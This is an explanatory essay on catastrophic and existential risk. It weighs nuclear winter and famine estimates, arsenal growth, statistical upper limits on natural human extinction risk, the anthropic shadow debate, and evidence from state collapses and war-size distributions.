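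How long smoke lasts depends largely on its height. It lasts about a week in the lower atmosphere but can last years in the stratosphere. Soot, the black part of smoke, absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can carry it higher. Satellites recorded smoke from Australian bushfires rising this way from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

The Australian fires partly support the theory. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of their smoke reached the stratosphere, though the uncertainty is almost as large as the estimate. But the smoke was only about 2.5 per cent soot. In some models of nuclear war, all of the smoke in the stratosphere is soot, which makes it rise higher and stay longer. Cities contain a lot of plastic, oil and asphalt, so their smoke would probably be sootier than a forest's, but nobody knows by how much.

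The National Academies compare several simulations of a nuclear war that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. About a third of the soot in the stratosphere is left after two or three years in one model and after about eight years in another. The world cools by about 1.4 °C on average, and the cold is worst two to four years after the war. Land cools more than the sea. In one simulation, northern regions such as Ukraine and the Canadian prairies are 1.5 to 5 °C colder in summer.

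Thirty times as much soot causes less than thirty times as much cooling, because once the sky is dark there is little sunlight left to block. The curve that the National Academies fitted to the simulations levels off at a global cooling of about 10 °C. The curve is based on a few model runs, but it suggests that beyond some point, extra soot would mostly make the cold last longer.

Food production would fall because crops need warmth and light. In 2022 an international team combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. They then calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year if it gave as many people as possible just enough food to survive.

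| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the third describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the third war, world crop production falls by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. About a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model are alive and fed after two years.

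The third row is close to a worst case. In it, 4,400 warheads explode over cities and industrial areas, while Kristensen and colleagues count about 3,900 deployed warheads worldwide. Many of those would fail or be aimed at missile silos and other targets with little to burn. The largest war the National Academies propose for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, and they think countries would be more likely to use around half of their arsenals than all of them.

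### How much soot would rise?

Early estimates of nuclear winter were for much larger wars. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from such a war could cut summer noon sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues studied a 5,000-megaton war that produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. They found that temperatures in the middle of northern continents would drop to about −23 °C. The National Research Council estimated in 1985 that 180 million tonnes of smoke would lower temperatures by 10 to 20 °C within weeks. These weights are for all smoke, so they are not comparable with the soot weights in the table. Soot made up only about 30 per cent of the smoke in the 1983 study.

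Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Owen Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that cities contain 11 tonnes of flammable material per inhabitant. In their model, 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere cooled the world by 1.25 °C, and the effects lasted about ten years.

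In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied a similar war and got a very different answer. They simulated how the fires would spread, assuming the amount of fuel found in a generic American suburb. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on temperature was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather.

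The two groups therefore differ by a factor of more than twenty on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, but much less on what it would do there. The National Academies report that when the Los Alamos team put 5 million tonnes directly into the stratosphere in their own model, the simulated climate cooled by up to 2 °C. The main question is whether a modern city would burn as Hiroshima did. A suburb with gardens and wide roads may not, but it is a poor stand-in for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, similarly found that smoke that rose only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate, while more intense fires had larger effects.

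Between February and August 1945, American air raids burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, about a third of the area that the war in Toon and Robock's scenario would burn. Researchers have looked for a resulting cooling in the temperature records but cannot confirm one. This is only weak evidence against the high estimates, because the fires were spread over six months, many may not have sent smoke very high, and the records of the time are too poor to show a small effect.

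Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt them. If nuclear winter is real, a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation could still starve, which weakens the case for weapons designed for a first strike. Scouras, by contrast, complains that some campaigners and scientists exaggerate the effects because they think the threat of extinction will persuade people to disarm. Both may be right about motives, but experiments on how cities burn would do more to settle the dispute.

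The National Academies' study of 2025 did not settle the question either. The US Congress had asked for a review, and the committee did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty grows with each step from the explosions to the effects on society, and it called for a programme in which different teams model the same war scenarios. It did not cover fallout, which was outside its task. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the range of possible outcomes. That makes sense for military planning, but the risk of extinction lies in the extreme cases. A United Nations panel whose wider task includes radiation will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

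The dispute greatly affects the estimated number of deaths. If the factor of twenty also applied to a war between the United States and Russia, the soot would fall from 150 million tonnes to about 7 million, and the world would cool by about 2 °C. Hundreds of millions of people might still starve. The dispute matters less to the question of extinction, because many people survive even under the high estimates.

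### Would anyone survive?

Scouras sees "no credible scenario" in which a nuclear war would leave too few people to repopulate the world. He argues this mainly by reviewing the proposed mechanisms, from ignition of the atmosphere to nuclear winter, and adds that few scientists seem to consider nuclear winter an extinction threat. This argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because the fact that three fears were mistaken does not show that a fourth is. Better reasons to think that people would survive come from the famine models themselves.

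In those models, the cold is worst in the northern continents, where most of the likely targets are. Australia does much better than most countries because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and its wheat harvest falls only a little or even grows. New Zealand also suffers less than most. Fish catches fall less than harvests on land. People without farms or metal tools survived the last ice age, when the world was about 5 °C colder than now. That comparison is imperfect because the ice age came on slowly and the sky was not dark, but the survivors of a nuclear war would have stored food and far more knowledge.

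Extinction also requires a death rate that is hard to reach. If a war and its aftermath killed 99.99 per cent of people, about 800,000 would remain. The last groups to die would be those who depend least on trade and live furthest from the fighting.

This optimism faces serious objections. The famine estimates stop at the end of the second year, before the worst harvests. The modellers assumed that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which a collapsing government would probably not manage. They also left out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and medicine. Millions of refugees might try to reach Australia and New Zealand, and critics doubt that those countries could protect their food. These problems could greatly increase the number of deaths, but to cause extinction they would have to kill everyone in every refuge, including fishing communities on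 islands that few refugees could reach.

People would probably also have survived a nuclear war in 1986, but this is less certain than for a war today. The arsenals of 1986 held nearly six times as many warheads as today's, and many of them were larger. A war would have produced more fallout, and the cold might have lasted longer. But few targets were in the Southern Hemisphere, and the cooling would have levelled off.

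A different worry is that survivors would never rebuild, but that depends on how societies recover more than on what bombs do.

### A larger arms race

Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, agrees that a war with current arsenals would be very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 per cent. But he points out that arsenals could become much larger. Cold War arsenals were several times the size of today's, and the world is much richer now.

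Shulman bases his argument on costs. The United States spends about a thirtieth of its national income on its military, down from about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s. A tenth would now be more than 2 trillion dollars a year. If half of that went on nuclear weapons, and a long-range missile cost 50 million dollars with everything included, the country could buy about 20,000 missiles a year. Each could carry several warheads. If China did the same, the two countries could have millions of warheads after about ten years. Shulman adds that mass production might lower the price, and that artificial intelligence and robots could make economies, and therefore arsenals, larger.

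An arsenal of that size would require no new science and could directly destroy most of the Earth's land, which today's arsenal cannot. If a 100-kiloton warhead burned land in proportion to its yield, two million of them would burn an area larger than all the land on Earth. Under a more realistic assumption about how damage grows with yield, they could still destroy more than half of it.

It is much less clear why anyone would build such an arsenal. The superpowers stopped far short of it, partly because more warheads would have had no useful targets. A government that wanted to deter an enemy would gain nothing by aiming at villages in Papua New Guinea. Shulman's stronger point may be that a war on this scale would probably involve other weapons too, such as engineered diseases and swarms of drones, which could reach people the bombs had missed.

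The legal barriers to an arms race have weakened. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States made its last declaration under the treaty, of 1,419 warheads, in March 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited how many nuclear warheads either country can deploy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still commits both countries to negotiate about disarmament, but neither limits the number of warheads.

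Neither country has rushed to build more warheads. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. But it expects that countries will soon add new warheads faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by 141 in a year, and at that pace it would take thousands of years to reach a million.

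### What this means for the date

If humanity counts as able to destroy itself once known science allows it, the best date is around 1951, when the first workable hydrogen bomb was designed. A country could in theory have covered the world's land with atomic bombs instead, but it would have needed about eleven million of the Hiroshima size. Hydrogen bombs made enormous yields affordable. The physicist Leo Szilard had warned on American radio in February 1950 that such weapons could be made to kill everyone with radiation, and strategists later wrote about a "doomsday machine" that would do so automatically. No country is known to have built a weapon that could kill everyone, even among those with the money and engineers to do it.

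If we count only weapons that have been built, there is probably no date when they became able to kill everyone. The six bombs of 1945 could not have done it, and neither could the 2,218 warheads of 1954, when Russell gave his broadcast. If the arsenals of the 1980s might have killed everyone, the date could fall within the Cold War, but humanity may since have lost that capacity, because the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent. The usual picture of a threshold that humanity crossed permanently fits the knowledge of how to build the weapons better than it fits the weapons themselves.

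We can say with more confidence when nuclear weapons became able to cause a worldwide famine, though the date depends on the high estimates of soot. The worst modelled war used 4,400 warheads. The world total passed that number in 1956 and reached 22,069 in 1960. Cities were smaller then and bombers might not have reached their targets, so the late 1950s are a better guess than 1956 itself. On the same estimates, the hundred or so bombs that the United States had in 1948 might have caused a smaller famine, if it had had the aircraft to deliver them all.

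If the capacity counts only once people recognise it, the date differs for fallout and smoke. The public began to fear extinction by fallout in 1954, though that fear was exaggerated. Scientists did not work out the danger from smoke until 1982 and 1983, roughly 25 years after the arsenals had become large enough to cause it.

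## How low was the risk of extinction before modern technology?

Before modern technology, the chance that natural causes would end humanity in a given year was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The second limit is about 1 in 870 per century, close to the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 that Ord gave in his Future of Life Institute interview. The true risk may have been much smaller, and Ord's best guess in *The Precipice* is about 1 in 10,000 per century.

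Nobody can measure the extinction rate directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never died out. Researchers could add up the estimated risks from asteroids, eruptions and every other known hazard, but they would miss any hazard that nobody has thought of. The length of time humanity has survived is more useful evidence, because our ancestors lived through the unknown hazards as well as the known ones.

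### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

With a constant hazard rate μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). If μ was 1 in a million per year, humanity had an 82 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years. If μ was 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance was e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. Humanity did last that long, so the higher rate is very hard to believe.

To turn this into a limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible rate with a reference rate of 1 in 100 million per year. At the reference rate, survival for 200,000 years is 99.8 per cent certain, so the relative likelihood of any other rate is almost exactly e^(−μ*t*). They then ask which rate has a relative likelihood of 0.1, meaning that it makes our survival only a tenth as probable as the reference rate does:

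e^(−μ*t*) = 0.1, so μ = ln(10) / *t* = 2.303 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000.

For a relative likelihood of one in a million, 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million) replaces 2.303, and the limit is about 1 in 14,000. A record ten times as long makes the limit ten times as strict, so the record's start date matters.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk at relative likelihood 0.1 | Yearly risk at one in a million |
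|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The Moroccan fossils have some more primitive features, so it is debatable whether they belong in the record. The last row needs more caution because it describes the extinction of a whole genus, *Homo*, which includes *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and several other species besides our own. The genus survived as long as any one of its species did, and most of them died out during those two million years. The limit of 1 in 870,000 is therefore good evidence about the risk to the genus, but weaker evidence about the risk to a single species.

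The chance that the rate is as high as 1 in 87,000 depends on the prior as well as the relative likelihood, so a relative likelihood of 0.1 does not mean a 10 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought that rate ten times as probable as the reference rate would now think the two equally probable. For a rate of 1 in 14,000 to end up as probable as the reference rate, they would have to start with odds of a million to one in its favour, which is why the paper treats 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit.

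The rate need not have been constant either. If it varied, the same calculation limits only its average over the whole period, which could be low even if the risk was high for a small part of it. Ten thousand years at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would have given humanity a 63 per cent chance of dying out. But if the other 190,000 years carried no risk, the average would be only 1 in 200,000, well within the limits.

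### Other species and known disasters

If these limits were badly wrong, we would expect species like ours to die out more often than the limits allow, or deadly disasters to be more common than the limits suggest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for evidence of both.

Estimates from fossils put the extinction rate of mammals as high as 1.8 per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Other estimates are several times lower. *Homo sapiens* may be safer than a typical mammal because it lives in many places and eats many things. Its large population is also an advantage, but a recent one.

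The closest comparison is with other hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominin species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction is constant over time, a median of 620,000 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 900,000, or roughly 1 in 9,000 per century. If our species was typical, its natural risk was about a tenth of the yearly limit of 1 in 87,000.

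Most of the known disasters are rarer still. An asteroid at least 5 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 6 million years. Asteroids 1 kilometre wide hit about every 500,000 years, but they would probably leave survivors. Flood basalt eruptions, which cover enormous areas with lava, happen about every 32 million years, and stars explode dangerously close to the Earth even less often. There have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, counting the lesser ones, or about one every 30 million years.

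Supervolcanoes are the exception. An older study estimated that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 study estimated once every 17,000 years, which is about five times as often as the 1 in 87,000 limit. If the newer figure is right, though, humanity has lived through about a dozen of these eruptions, so a typical one can hardly have had a large chance of killing everyone.

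The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it reduced humanity to perhaps 1,000 people, but others doubt this. Climate records from East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, although they average over decades and could miss a short one, and people at sites in South Africa did well both before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. If humanity had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, the other great apes would probably show more signs of a crash.

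### Only survivors can do this sum

All estimates based on our own survival face the same objection: whoever makes them will find that their species has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to calculate the extinction rate. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that for this reason the long survival of life on Earth gives "a false sense of security".

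The extinctions of other mammals largely escape this objection, since people would be here to count them either way. To test how much it weakens the record of *Homo sapiens*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model how long a species takes to produce observers, by which they mean members able to study their species' past. They assume that observers appeared before extinction, and then ask how probable a record as long as ours is at each extinction rate. They do this under four different assumptions about timing:

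- Observers appear by a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, which is equally likely every year.
- The event becomes more likely over time, for example because the population grows.
- Several chance events have to happen in sequence.
- Observers always appear after exactly the same number of years.

Under the first assumption, the limits change little. Even if observers would on average take billions of years to appear, the relative likelihood rises only from e^(−μ*t*) to (1 + μ*t*)e^(−μ*t*). This moves the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

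In a dangerous world, any species that produced observers would probably have done so early. Suppose that a species typically dies out after 1,000 years, and that observers appear by chance, after a million years on average. Very few species would ever produce observers. Those that did would do so after only about 1,000 years on average, because species would rarely last much longer. Scientists in such a world would therefore usually find that their species had a short past, so our species' long past is still evidence that the world is not so dangerous.

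The second and third assumptions give similar results if the chance rises gently or there are only a few steps. With two steps, the lucky observers in this example would have a past of about 2,000 years. The bias grows with the number of steps, because arriving early then takes more luck. With sixteen very slow steps, observers should expect to find a record of about 200,000 years even if the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000. But that version puts the chance that observers appear within the first 10,000 years at less than one in a trillion, and the authors think nobody could be so sure that they wouldn't.

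If observers always take the same time to appear, every species that produces them has a past at least that long, however dangerous its world, so surviving those years is no evidence that the risk was low. If observers take exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record are informative, and the limit weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. If they take the full 200,000 years, the record sets no limit.

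One argument against the fixed time is that chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. Another is archaeological. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa had them as early as 164,000 years ago. If one group could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing was not rigid.

This evidence is suggestive at best, since art and stone blades are far from science. Farming, which came before writing and science, began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the climate may have determined when people could start farming. But there was also a warm period about 125,000 years ago, and it is hard to show that farming could not have begun then.

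### The anthropic shadow

A similar argument applies to the geological record. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković observes that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but nobody could find traces of one that happened yesterday, because nobody would be left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argue that scientists underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented our existence, because such events can't appear in our past.

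Their example is a giant eruption that has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity's ancestors have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. Out of 200 planets like the Earth, 100 would have no eruption, and observers would appear on all of them. The other 100 would have an eruption, and observers would appear on only 10. So 10 of the 110 planets with observers, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Observers who judged the chance of an eruption by their own planet's history would on average estimate it at 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

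In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets that have had one is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). The deadlier the event, the smaller this share. If nobody could survive it, nobody would ever find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of its risk based on history. They suggest that very large impacts may be an example. If an object 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater, so they argue that the absence of such a crater does not show that these objects are rare.

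The shadow matters less where the evidence comes from beyond the Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and neither depends on what has happened to the Earth. The risk from supervolcanoes is harder to estimate, because nearly all the evidence about how often they erupt is in the Earth's rocks.

Tegmark and Bostrom had found a way to avoid the problem for events that destroy or sterilise whole planets. Some physicists worried that powerful particle accelerators might turn the Earth into a black hole or into a strange, dense form of matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally, so if such disasters were common, some of the other planets should have suffered them, but no planet from Mercury to Neptune has in 4.6 billion years.

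That check fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space itself. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere. For this case they used the age of the Earth. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and many habitable planets formed earlier. If space was often sterilised, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived. With an average time τ between sterilisations, the share of observers whose planet formed at time *t* is proportional to

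*f*(*t*) e^(−*t*/τ),

where *f*(*t*) is the rate at which habitable planets formed. If τ was 1.1 billion years, only about 1 observer in 1,000 would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that these events happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. Since cosmic rays should trigger them at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, the yearly risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion.

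This limit is much stricter than any in the table, but it applies only to events that would sterilise the Earth. It does not cover an eruption that killed every human but left the insects alive, so the method cannot replace the estimates based on human survival.

### Does the shadow exist?

Several later writers have argued that there is no such bias, and that our long survival can be treated as evidence that the risk was low. The fullest reply is by the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth and studies its past eruptions, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so the shadow does not affect her. If she learns that Earth has gone a very long time without such an eruption, she should conclude that they are rare. Jack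 knows everything about Earth's history that she does, and differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill. Thomas argues that this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should draw the same conclusion.

Anyone alive today must find a past without extinction, but Thomas thinks the fact that anyone on Earth is alive today is itself evidence about the risk. The usual comparison is with someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only big fish. She learns nothing about how many small ones there are, because they would have slipped through. Thomas finds this comparison misleading because the mesh can also be evidence. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide mesh would be evidence that there were no small ones.

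Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where life always survives, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. Observers will exist on all the safe planets and on about one dangerous planet. All of them will find that life on their planet has survived. If they all conclude that their planet is safe, about 1,000 out of 1,001 will be right.

The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the true rate is 1 in 2 and wants to predict what survivors will find. But scientists know what they have found and want to estimate the true rate. Thomas shows that two effects then cancel. Given that life survived, a low count of eruptions suggests a true rate higher than the count implies, but long survival suggests that the true rate is low. The observed frequency is therefore a good guide to the true rate if the record is long enough. Ćirković and colleagues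 allow for only the first effect.

Thomas finds the same mistake in the four models of observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers, and ask only what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is part of the evidence. The chance that humanity has survived until now and has also produced observers is

(chance of surviving until now) × (chance that observers appear by now, if humanity survives).

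The second part does not depend on the extinction rate, so it does not affect comparisons between rates. The first part is e^(−μ*t*), the formula they started with. The limit of 1 in 87,000 therefore holds even if observers always take exactly 200,000 years. For vacuum decay, the simple method, which uses only the survival of our part of space, gives a stricter limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's more elaborate one. At the 95 per cent level, it puts the average time between events at more than about 4.5 billion years, compared with their figure of more than 2.5 billion.

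Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines a player who picks up one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player points the gun at his head, pulls the trigger and survives. A player who plans to use the same gun again has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving two rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for one who plans to switch. The survivor therefore has a reason to keep his gun, which he would not have if surviving were no evidence of which gun he held.

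The shadow is easier to defend when a hazard is equally common everywhere and a vast number of planets are inhabited. Some of those planets will survive by luck whatever the rate is, so it is no surprise that somebody survives. Thomas's argument still applies, because we know that this planet survived, not just that some planet did. Crisford finds that the shadow returns only if we also reason as though we were picked at random from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. He considers that choice arbitrary, and it is not clear what "the same stage" would mean on another planet.

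The argument depends on disputed ideas about how to reason from one's own existence. Thomas relies on a principle he developed in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), that people should normally match their degree of belief to the chances they know. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor worked through an example under the two best-known rival theories, including the self-sampling assumption, and found that survival was evidence of low risk under both. The critics seem to have the stronger case. The dispute matters little for estimates of the risk to our own species, because even the original models weaken the limits by less than half unless the arrival of observers was very nearly fixed in advance.

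### Risks that our ancestors did not face

More seriously, the limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Asteroids were as dangerous in the Stone Age as they are now, so humanity's survival through that period is evidence about the risk they pose today. It is not evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which did not exist then, and the eighty years since 1945 are far too short a period for the same calculation to rule out much.

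Some risks are only partly natural. A new disease that might once have killed only one isolated group can now travel by air to every continent. A government might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The limits on natural risk are still somewhat useful in these cases. If natural diseases now had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions would have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or at least 870 times under the strictest limit, so most of the danger would be human-made.

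Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-caused risk is probably greater than natural risk, but they admit that their estimate of human-caused risk is much more speculative. Like Ord, they use the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example, but they use President Kennedy's odds of war, between one in three and even, and assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that a war would cause extinction. That makes the risk in 1962 at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. The result depends on the assumed 1 in 1,000. If the true figure was 1 in 100,000, the risk that year would have been below even the limit of 1 in 87,000.

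Our own ancestors probably drove some other hominins to extinction. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, and competition between the two is one of the main explanations. If that explanation is correct, humans could wipe out another kind of human long before they had modern weapons, though this is different from a species destroying itself. A Neanderthal who did the same calculation 50,000 years ago, counting from the split with our lineage, would have had a record of about 540,000 years and an upper limit on extinction risk of about 1 in 230,000 per year. The arrival of modern humans was a new risk, and no one could have predicted it from that record.

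## What do the collapses of past societies tell us about a global one?

Societies have often collapsed, so researchers can count cases, which they cannot do for human extinction. Pre-modern states lasted about three centuries on average. Most ended without a wider collapse, and no collapse has ever been global. The record therefore shows fairly well how often states end, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if they all failed together. Even after a global collapse, several further steps would have to follow before humans went extinct.

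### How long states last

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, Luke Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires larger than a million square kilometres at only 155. The shortest-lived state he mentions, a Chinese dynasty, lasted four years, while the Byzantine Empire lasted more than a thousand.

States lasted 326 years on average, so about 1 in 326 ended each year. If the risk was constant, a state had a 26 per cent chance of ending within a century, and the largest empires had a 48 per cent chance. The yearly rate for states is more than 250 times the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 for humanity's yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

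The risk may not be constant, however. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for signs that states age, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study death rates. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that had lasted that long ended soon afterwards. They used two databases, one of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another of 291, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a BBC article by members of the team. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk was the same at every age, but in these larger databases it rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's existence and then levelled off.

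Part of that rise may come from how historians choose their cases. A state that fell after ten years left fewer records than one that lasted for centuries, and some scholars would not call it a state. If the databases miss many short-lived states, young states will look safer than they were.

A larger difficulty is that the end of a state need not be a collapse. The 324 states come from *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which includes coups within Chinese dynasties and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The website of CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, describes a stricter version that counts only states that lost their independence for more than 25 years. Even that version would include a conquest that left every town standing. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or they may not have been states. These include the Maya,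 the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), some of the best-known cases of collapse.

These data therefore cannot give us a rate of societal collapse, but a computer model allows a very rough guess. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a model of Old World history in which 30 per cent of states broke down from within and neighbours annexed the rest. If real states ended in the same proportions and lasted 326 years on average, there would have been about one internal breakdown for every 1,100 years of a state's existence.

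The effects of collapse on people also varied. Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi with at least 10,000 inhabitants around AD 1100, lost half its population within fifty years, and a little over a century later everyone had left the region around it. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but the eastern half of its empire lasted another thousand years. We don't know how many people died in either case, because those who move from a city to a farm leave little for archaeologists to find. Kemp thinks many people were better off afterwards. When Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, a provincial governor claimed in his tomb that people had eaten their children, yet archaeologists have found little sign of mass starvation, and the tombs of ordinary people became richer.

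### Why the largest war is a poor guide

Wars can bring down several states at once, and we have better data on their size. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. These figures leave out civilians.

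A distribution like this has a heavy tail, so very large events are rare but much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Human height has a thin tail, so if someone broke the record of 2.72 metres for the tallest man, it would probably be by a few centimetres. Clauset imagines Americans with the same average height as now, but distributed like the sizes of wars. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured a few thousand of these people would probably get the average badly wrong, because they would miss the giants.

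For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset finds that the data fit a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−1.53). The chance that a war kills *at least* *x* people is then proportional to *x*^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. If a future war exceeded the Second World War, the formula gives a 69 per cent chance that it would kill at least twice as many soldiers and a 30 per cent chance that it would kill at least ten times as many. We can therefore learn little from the largest war so far about how large the next record might be.

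Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. If the same curve continued without limit, the chance of a war with 8 billion battle deaths would be about 2 per cent per century. We can't use this figure to estimate extinction risk, because the curve is based on wars that killed up to 17 million soldiers with the weapons of their time, and it contains no information about whether any weapon could kill everyone.

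In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied conflicts over the past 2,000 years, taking into account that a war cannot kill more people than exist. They stretched the scale of casualties so that the world's population lay infinitely far away, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and then converted the results back to the original scale. Even with this limit, their estimate of the true average was considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars, probably because the very largest wars are so rare that the record contains too few of them.

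Wars vary so much partly because they can escalate after they begin. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared the deaths in each year of a war with those in the year before, for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold as to fall by the same factor. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, since only 18 of them lasted more than a year.

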